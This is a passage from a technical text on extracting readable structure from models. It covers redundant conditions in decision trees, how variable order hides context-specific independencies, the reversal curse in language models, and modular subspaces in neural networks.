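A researcher who picks the form that colleagues like best may therefore pick the wrong one for a bank. Preferences are also weak evidence of understanding. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, difficulty ratings mostly followed response times, but the participants were paid per task, so they may have disliked slow questions.

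### Conditions that a path does not need

Even a small tree can list conditions that its conclusion does not need. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) gives an example from a textbook, a tree that classifies drawings as crosses or circles. It first tests whether y is above 0.73 and, if not, whether x is above 0.64. Drawings that pass either test get the same class. So if x is above 0.64, y makes no difference, and the second path's condition on y is redundant, as in the tree over A and B. (The paper's text names x as the irrelevant variable, but that cannot be right, because x decides the class when y is at most 0.73.)

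*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) calls a path redundant if some of its conditions can be dropped with the class still certain. The conditions left when no more can be dropped form a sufficient reason. To find one, we drop each condition in turn, and put it back if the remaining conditions are compatible with a path to another class.

We can apply this to a tree CPT by treating each distinct distribution as a class. For example, the path "U false, V false, W false" in our tree ends in 0.4.

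- Without the condition on U, the path to 0.9 becomes possible, so we keep it.
- Without the condition on V, the only other leaf we can reach is the one for "U false, V true", which also holds 0.4, so we drop it.
- Without the condition on W, the path to 0.7 becomes possible, so we keep it.

The tree does not show the independence that holds in the remaining context, "U false, W false", but a simple check on the finished tree recovers it. This context overlaps with that of another leaf, so it can be a line in a set of rules but not a leaf of this tree.

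For some functions, every decision tree contains redundant conditions. Izza and colleagues prove this for a function of m binary inputs that is 1 if any input is 1. Whatever the order of the tests, a path continues to the next input until a test finds a 1. The longest path to the answer 1 therefore has m conditions, although the last one is enough by itself. For example, if any of 20 sensors can set off an alarm, one path includes 19 sensors that were not triggered before it reaches the one that was.

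They also measured redundancy in trees learned from 67 public data sets with two tools, Interpretable AI (IAI), limited to depth 6, and ITI, an older tree learner:

| | IAI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant paths, average | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Share of possible inputs on redundant paths, average | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| The same share, highest for any data set | 89% | 98% |

Trees from algorithms that search for the best small tree were no better, with between 55% and 75% of the paths redundant in published examples. One of these paths tests all five features, although two are enough to determine the class. The gap can be much wider in the larger trees that ITI grew. In a tree for a thyroid disease data set, one path has 40 tests, but five or six features are enough. Some of the 40 tests may repeat features, because ITI can test the same feature several times along a path.

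These figures are for trees with class labels. Redundancy in a tree CPT cannot exceed redundancy in the same tree with labels, because conditions that fix the distribution also fix the label. If every leaf holds a different distribution, no path is redundant, since dropping any condition makes some other leaf reachable. Surrogate trees fitted to a network's probabilities usually have leaves that all differ slightly, so the check would find no redundancy unless we first merged leaves whose distributions agree within a tolerance.

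Izza and colleagues conclude that we should not call decision trees interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. Their evidence supports the claim about length. The reader studies suggest that the extra length takes readers only a little more time, at least for short descriptions. The greater danger is that a reader assumes a listed condition is necessary and concludes that V matters when it doesn't. Removing redundant conditions fixes this and took 0.06 seconds per tree on average for IAI and 0.29 seconds for ITI, although finding the shortest possible explanation is NP-hard.

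### Size against fidelity

Removing redundant conditions shortens a description without changing its predictions, but any further shortening makes it less faithful to the network. The eight outputs of the network we used to compare surrogate trees range from 0.05 to 0.95. The table shows how much the fit improves as the tree grows, with each leaf predicting the network's average output for the inputs that reach it.

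| Leaves | Tests | Average deviation | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.256 | 0.555 |
| 2 | U | 0.132 | 0.44 |
| 3 | U, then V if U is false | 0.068 | 0.44 |
| 4 | U, then V | 0.020 | 0.10 |
| 5 | also W if U is true and V is false | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 6 | also W whenever U is true | 0 | 0 |

Adding the fourth leaf reduces the largest error the most, and leaves after the fifth reduce it little further. Going from two leaves to five would reduce it from 0.44 to 0.025. This would take a reader about three seconds longer if Lage and colleagues' estimate of about one second per line also held for the leaves of a tree. For descriptions of up to about ten lines, it therefore seems a mistake to give up much fidelity for brevity. The estimate may not hold for a tree with hundreds of leaves.

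A larger tree does not always help, though, when the goal is to predict the data rather than a network's outputs. On a data set about adults' incomes, IAI's tree had 83 nodes and a test accuracy of 78%, while ITI's had 509 nodes and an accuracy of 73%. The two learners differ in more than the size of their trees, so this comparison is only suggestive.

*How Simple Can It Get?* plots each simplified rule's gain in perceived ease against its loss in PR-AUC, a measure of how well a model finds rare cases such as fraud without raising false alarms. This is a better basis for choosing a rule than ease alone, but PR-AUC compares the rule with actual outcomes. For an extracted description, we need to measure how much agreement with the network is lost.

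Reader studies can also miss whether people understand the network. Lage and colleagues marked an answer as correct if it followed from the decision set, which is the right test of whether people can read decision sets. But a person could apply the two-leaf tree above correctly and still believe the false independencies it implies. To find out whether a description helps people understand a network, we have to compare their answers with the network's outputs on new cases, as the user study of anchors did.

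## How the structure depends on the order and choice of variables

Every method described so far starts from a child and a list of its parents. For tabular data the analyst chooses them, and in a language model the order of the text determines them. This matters because the conditional probability tables for one order of the variables can show a context-specific independence (CSI) that the tables for another order do not, even when both sets describe the same distribution.

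### One distribution in two orders

Let S and Y be independent fair coins. When S = 0, X is also a fair coin, whatever Y is. When S = 1, X is 1 with probability 0.9 if Y = 1 and 0.2 if Y = 0.

In the order S, Y, X, the tables for S and Y need one number each. The table for X needs three (0.5, 0.9 and 0.2) because its two columns with S = 0 are equal. Five numbers therefore describe the distribution, and the table for X shows that Y is irrelevant to X when S = 0.

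Now write the same distribution in the order X, Y, S. The probability that X = 1 is 0.525. The probability that Y = 1 is 0.667 if X = 1 and 0.316 if X = 0. Bayes' rule gives the table for S:

| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| P(S = 1) | 0.643 | 0.286 | 0.167 | 0.615 |

All four columns differ, so this order needs seven numbers and no table shows the independence. But multiplying the three factors for X = 1, Y = 1 and S = 0 gives 0.525 × 0.667 × 0.357 = 0.125, and the other three combinations with S = 0 also come to 0.125, so X and Y are still independent fair coins when S = 0.

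In this order, the independence of X and Y given S = 0 depends on numbers in different tables, so a method that only compares columns within one table cannot find it. The odds that Y = 1 are 2 when X = 1 and 0.46 when X = 0. Learning that S = 0 multiplies the first odds by 0.5 and the second by 2.17, so both become 1.

An estimate from data could be misleading. With 1,000 cases, the columns 0.643 and 0.615 would be estimated from about 350 and 325 cases, too few to tell them apart. A learner that merges similar columns would probably report "X equals Y" as a context for S. That context does not exist in the true distribution, and the learner would still miss the one that does.

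There are six possible orders. The table counts equal columns once.

| Order | Numbers needed | Does a table show the independence? |
|---|---|---|
| S, Y, X or Y, S, X | 5 | Yes, in the table for X |
| S, X, Y or X, S, Y | 6 | Yes, in the table for Y |
| X, Y, S or Y, X, S | 7 | No |

A CSI is a fact about the joint distribution, and it appears as local structure only if its context variables come early enough. Here S has to come before whichever of X and Y is last. Even that may not be enough if there are other variables. For example, if W is 1 exactly when X and Y are equal, and the order is S, Y, W, X, then Y and W together determine X, so X depends on Y given W even when S = 0.

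### Parent contexts and staged trees

The definition of a parent context that Poole uses depends on a total order of the variables. A parent context for a variable is an assignment of values to some of its predecessors, given which the variable is independent of its other predecessors. In the order S, Y, X, the smallest parent contexts for X are "S = 0", "S = 1 and Y = 1" and "S = 1 and Y = 0". In the order X, Y, S, no parent context for X or Y can include S, because S comes after both. The smallest parent contexts for S are then the four combinations of values of X and Y.

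An independence can also be stated without any order. Alexandr, Duarte and Vill (2022), in *Decomposable Context-Specific Models*, write each CSI as a set of equations on the joint probabilities. For the coins there is one equation:

P(X=1, Y=1, S=0) · P(X=0, Y=0, S=0) − P(X=1, Y=0, S=0) · P(X=0, Y=1, S=0) = 0

Both products are 0.125², so the equation holds. With S = 1, the difference between the products is 0.225 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.025 ≈ 0.044, so the independence fails. If the CSI does not mention some variables, we first sum the probabilities over their values.

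Research on staged trees compares models that use different variable orders. A staged tree branches on the variables in a chosen order, so each node represents the values of the variables branched on so far. Two nodes belong to the same stage if the next variable has the same distribution at both. In the order S, Y, X, the nodes "S = 0, Y = 0" and "S = 0, Y = 1" form one stage, but in the order X, Y, S, each of the four nodes where the tree branches on S is its own stage.

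A general staged tree can put any nodes of a level into one stage, which allows contexts in the broad sense. Duarte and Solus (2021), in *Representation of Context-Specific Causal Models with Observational and Interventional Data*, study a restricted type called a CStree, in which each stage contains all the nodes that agree on fixed values of certain earlier variables, so its contexts are narrow. In tests on simulated and real data, the restriction did not reduce predictive accuracy much. The restriction also lets them replace the tree with a collection of ordinary graphs for different contexts. For the coins, one graph has arrows from S and Y to X, and another, for S = 0, has no edge between X and Y.

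These graphs show when two CStrees with different orders describe the same set of distributions. By a well-known rule, two ordinary graphs are equivalent if they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures, which are pairs of arrows that point to the same child from parents with no edge between them. Duarte and Solus prove a version of this rule for CStrees, using the graphs of their contexts.

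By this rule, the orders S, Y, X and S, X, Y give different models for the coins. The first has a v-structure at X. The second needs an edge between S and Y, because Y depends on S once we know X, so its structure no longer shows that S and Y are independent. If S and Y were not independent, each order would need six numbers, and the only constraint in either would be that X and Y are independent when S = 0. No amount of passively recorded data could then show whether X influences Y or Y influences X when S = 1. Duarte and Solus use data from interventions to separate some equivalent models. For example, if we force X to take a value and the distribution of Y changes, X influences Y.

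An algorithm that uses only a model's structure can miss CSIs that other orders would show. In the order X, Y, S, it would miss the coins' independence, which follows from the particular numbers. Even listing all the CSIs that follow from the structure can be hard. Alexandr and colleagues cite a proof that this task is coNP-hard for the labelled graphs of Pensar and colleagues, so a method that is fast in all cases is unlikely, but they solve the task for a restricted family of CStrees.

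### Networks trained in one order

Unlike exact tables, a network can make different predictions when its variables are ordered differently, but Bengio and Bengio did not try to find a good order for theirs. They describe an earlier comparison by Frey, who used the logistic model without hidden units on 8 × 8 binary images of digits. Changing the pixel order made no significant difference to performance. Averaging the probabilities from ten random orders slightly improved the likelihood but not classification.

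This result concerns prediction and doesn't guarantee the same structure in every order. In the coin example, the likelihood is exactly the same in every order, but two of the six orders hide the independence. An extraction method can therefore find a context in one network and none in another that fits the data equally well.

The order of the variables affects the fit when the form of the conditional distributions is too restrictive for some orders. Uria (2015), in *Connectionist multivariate density-estimation and its application to speech synthesis*, explains this for networks that predict each continuous variable with a single bell curve. Suppose x₂ has a bell-shaped distribution around 0, and x₁ is x₂² plus a little noise. If the network predicts x₂ first and then x₁, one bell curve is enough at each step. If it predicts x₁ first, a value of 4 for x₁ means that x₂ is close to either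 2 or −2, and a single bell curve for x₂ has to centre on 0, where there are almost no cases.

Uria measured the effect of pixel order on models of small natural-image patches. Fifteen networks took the pixels in scan order, from top to bottom and left to right, and fifteen others each used a different random order. The average test log-likelihood was 144.0 nats for scan order and 144.9 for random orders. Scores varied about as much across random orders as across repeated runs with one order. When Uria replaced the single bell curve in each conditional distribution with a mixture of ten, scan order and the best random order both reached 153.7 nats. This fits the general rule that order matters less as the conditional distributions become more flexible.

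The first result may occur because scattered pixels reveal early whether a patch contains an edge. In scan order, the network has to allow for a possible edge at every pixel, so it predicts with a wider curve.

Trying every order is impractical for more than a few variables, since ten variables have 3,628,800 orders and each needs its own training run. Uria suggests putting causes before effects if they are known. For the coins, this puts S and Y before X, which gives the shortest description.

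We can also recover a hidden CSI from a network trained in the wrong order. For the coins in the order X, Y, S, we compute the joint probability of Y = 1 and S = 0 with X = 1 and with X = 0, then divide the first by the sum of the two to get P(X = 1 | Y = 1, S = 0) = 0.5. Doing the same for Y = 0 also gives 0.5, so X is independent of Y when S = 0. If the statement mentions every variable, this takes two runs of the network per column. We can ignore unmentioned variables at the end of the order, but we have to sum over the values of any others, and 20 binary variables have 1,048,576 combinations.

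### One network for every order

Uria avoids these sums by training one network for all orders at once. Each training step has three parts:

1. Pick a training case and a random set of its variables to reveal. The size of the set is also random, from none of the D variables to all but one.
2. Let the network predict every unrevealed variable from the revealed ones.
3. Add up the negative log-probabilities of the true values and multiply by D divided by the number of unrevealed variables, which corrects for the smaller number of predictions.

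If x₁ and x₄ are revealed out of five variables, the network predicts x₂, x₃ and x₅, and the multiplier is 5/3. Each variable has an extra input that indicates whether it is revealed. Without these inputs, the network cannot distinguish an unrevealed variable from a revealed variable with the value 0, and it performs poorly.

The trained network can estimate the distribution of any variable given any set of the others. For the coins there are 12 such distributions, one for each choice of child and parents. We can therefore get both P(X | S, Y) and P(S | X, Y) from the same network, and after training we can choose the order that puts the context first.

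However, multiplying the network's conditional probabilities in different orders generally gives different probabilities for the same case. Suppose it has learned every probability for the coins correctly except P(S = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1), which it estimates as 0.40 instead of 0.357. In its table for X, Y is still irrelevant when S = 0. But if we multiply its tables in the order X, Y, S, then when S = 0, the probability that X = 1 is 0.528 if Y = 1 and 0.5 if Y = 0. The independence depends on the order because the network does not define a single joint distribution, so a claim that such a network contains a CSI has to specify the order.

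Uria takes advantage of the disagreement by averaging the predictions of several orders, which gives a better fit than a single order. But averaging can remove a CSI even if every order has it. Suppose X and Y are independent under two orders when S = 0, and each variable equals 1 with probability 0.6 under the first order and 0.4 under the second. If both orders give S = 0 the same probability, the average gives X = 1 a probability of 0.52 when Y = 1 and 0.48 when Y = 0. The dependence is weak here because the two orders have similar probabilities.

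### Facts asked in reverse

A language model predicts text from left to right, so it learns to predict the later part of a sentence from the earlier part. After training on "A is the father of B", a model often cannot answer "Who is the father of B?", a failure that Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023. The answer can still be computed from the forward predictions, just as the coins' independence can be computed from the tables in the order X, Y, S. We could try every name in place of A and keep the one that makes B most probable. With a million names, this takes a million runs of the model, and ordinary training does not teach the model to do this search in a single prediction.

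The reversed question must be one that the original fact answers. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the usual shorthand, "A is B" and "B is A", can be misleading. "Every dog is an animal" does not imply that every animal is a dog, so a model is right not to infer the reverse.

A model could fail to reverse a fact because it does not know that "father" and "son" are inverses, or because it learned the fact in only one direction. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by training GPT-2-style models from scratch on artificial family records. After reading "A is the father of B", the models could answer "Who is the son of A?" in over 95% of cases under the best training conditions. Answering requires the inverse relation, but B still comes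 after A, as in training. Accuracy was far lower on questions that gave B and asked for A. It was just as low for symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse to learn.

The models' training text also stated people's jobs in both orders, as "chef is the job of A" and as "A's job is chef", and accuracy on these facts was nearly the same in both directions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the order of prediction causes most reversal failures. Their text used few templates and few kinds of relation, and they report results from single training runs.

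*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested which training signal removes the failure. The models were trained on most facts in both directions, so they could learn that a relation was reversible, but on the test facts only forwards. Ordinary next-token training gave nearly 0% accuracy on the reversed test facts. The paper also tested two methods that hide part of a sentence. In masked training, the model fills the gaps using the words on both sides. In the other method, which Pan and colleagues proposed in 2025, a left-to-right model receives a copy of the sentence with gaps and then predicts the complete sentence. The table shows accuracy on reversed facts, where the source is the first entity in the forward sentence.

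| Data | Masked training | Left-to-right with a gapped copy | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts, models trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that the model learns to predict the source from the rest of the fact only if training sometimes requires that prediction. In the last two rows, the masked model was BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and the left-to-right model was Gemma-3, with four billion, so the first two columns do not show which method is better.

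Even the models that could answer in both directions seem to have stored a fact and its reverse separately. The internal representation of a reversed fact was far from that of the forward fact. In the left-to-right models, a linear classifier could not distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse even from the step to an unrelated fact. In the masked models, it could not distinguish that step from the step to another fact about the same source. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that the two directions could still be connected nonlinearly.

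Better training data may be enough to reduce the failure. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model with a new data recipe and reached 50% on reversal tasks, compared with almost zero after training on forward facts alone. They also prove that a one-layer transformer can overcome the failure under this recipe, which suggests that the failure is not a fixed limit of left-to-right models.

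Removing the left-to-right order may not fully prevent reversal failures either. Diffusion language models fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, and Zhu and colleagues found almost no gap between directions in theirs, though they consider their diffusion training immature. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (October 2026) reports that other recent analyses still find reversal failures in models that attend in both directions. Proposed causes include names split into fragments and data that favour one direction. The paper also describes a related problem, in which editing a stored fact can change a model's answer to the forward question but not to the reversed one.

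As of October 2026, researchers can reduce reversal failures but have not shown that training makes a model learn the two directions as a single fact. The experiments with reported sizes used models of at most four billion parameters, so they do not show how often the largest models fail. An extracted rule for predicting B from A is no evidence of how the same model predicts A from B, so we have to test each direction separately.

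### Replacing or omitting a variable

Changing the variables can hide an independence even when the child stays last. Suppose the data for the coins record D instead of S, where D is 1 if S and Y differ. D and Y together determine S, so no information is lost. The table for X becomes:

| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P(X = 1) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Two columns are still equal, but they correspond to different values of both D and Y, so no value of D makes Y irrelevant and no value of Y makes D irrelevant. The CSI no longer holds in the narrow sense, only in the broad sense, with "D equals Y" as the context. A tree CPT needs four leaves instead of three.

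Leaving S out has a stronger effect. X is then 1 with probability 0.7 if Y = 1 and 0.35 if Y = 0, so Y always seems to matter, and the exception cannot be stated without S. Rabel and Runge's tests address this problem of unrecorded contexts.

Continuous variables behave the same way. Suppose two quantities shrink independently, so that the next x₁ is 0.9x₁ and the next x₂ is 0.5x₂. Each depends only on its own previous value, so the Jacobian has two zeros. If we instead record the sum u = x₁ + x₂ and the difference v = x₁ − x₂, the next u is 0.7u + 0.2v and the next v is 0.2u + 0.7v. The Jacobian now has no zeros, although the system has not changed. The zeros that Pandaram and colleagues counted in robotics tasks therefore depend on the simulator's coordinates as well as on the physics.

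New variables can also make a context easier to state. In Chuck and colleagues' example, a single threshold can express when the obstacle matters if the distance from the block to the obstacle is one of the variables, but no list of fixed positions can. A failure to find short contexts may therefore mean that the variables are badly chosen rather than that the network has no local structure.

### Units that respond to mixtures

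The choice of variables also matters for methods that look for structure inside a network, because hidden units are coordinates too, and training doesn't necessarily align them with the quantities we care about.

Suppose two hidden units have activations h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b, and one task uses only a while another uses only b. Setting h₁ to 0 damages both tasks because each unit depends on both quantities. Removing the component of the activity along the direction in which a varies leaves the units at b and −b, so the task that uses a fails and the other is unaffected. The tasks can therefore be separated only in rotated coordinates.

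In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (October 2026), Saha, Bergen and Khosla searched trained networks for such separations. For two tasks, they looked for a linear map that turns the hidden activity into one block of coordinates for each task and a third block for everything else. They compared three families of maps. The most restrictive only sorts the existing units into groups, the next allows rotations, and the most flexible allows any invertible linear map that does not stretch some directions much more than others. They then set one task's block to zero throughout a run, converted the activity back to the original units and measured how well the network still performed both tasks.

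The main test used recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. Of the two chosen tasks, one is to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus and the other is to report the stronger of two stimuli. The score is high if removing each block harms performance on its own task but not on the other.

| Where the tasks are separated | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
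| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the network with softplus units, a smooth relative of the ReLU, 74% of the units specialise in one of the two tasks, so even groups of units can separate the tasks. In the tanh network only 30% do, and removing groups of units harms both tasks. A better search for groups raised the tanh network's score only to 0.08. Linear subspaces separate the tasks fairly well in this network, but someone who analysed only single units would conclude that it has no separate parts for them.

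The separation is weaker in the tanh network than in the softplus network. The two tasks are probably easy to separate because they share no computational requirements. The most flexible maps include every rotation but score slightly lower than rotations on the softplus network, so the search does not always find the best-scoring map. A flexible map might also create a separation that the network does not use. Saha and colleagues conclude from control experiments that their maps reveal existing structure.

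They found a similar pattern in pretrained vision models, where they tried to separate an image's content from its artistic style. For the model Swin-Base, they counted how many of an image's nearest neighbours shared its style, and divided the count in the style block by the count in the content block, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. The ratio was 1.1 for groups of units, 7.2 for rotations and 16.1 for general linear maps. Language models gave comparable results for grammar and meaning. These tests measured only which images or sentences had similar representations and did not remove any block, so they are weaker evidence that the models compute the two properties separately. In ResNet vision models, style was hard to recover with any of the maps.

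The user must also choose in advance which two functions the method should separate. For the recurrent networks, the method uses the tasks' correct outputs, and for the pretrained models it uses pairs of inputs that share one property and differ in the other. It can test whether a suspected division exists in some set of linear coordinates, but it can't identify which divisions to look for. The resulting coordinates are weighted sums of many units, so someone still has to describe them in terms of the network's inputs before they can serve as the variables of a readable context.
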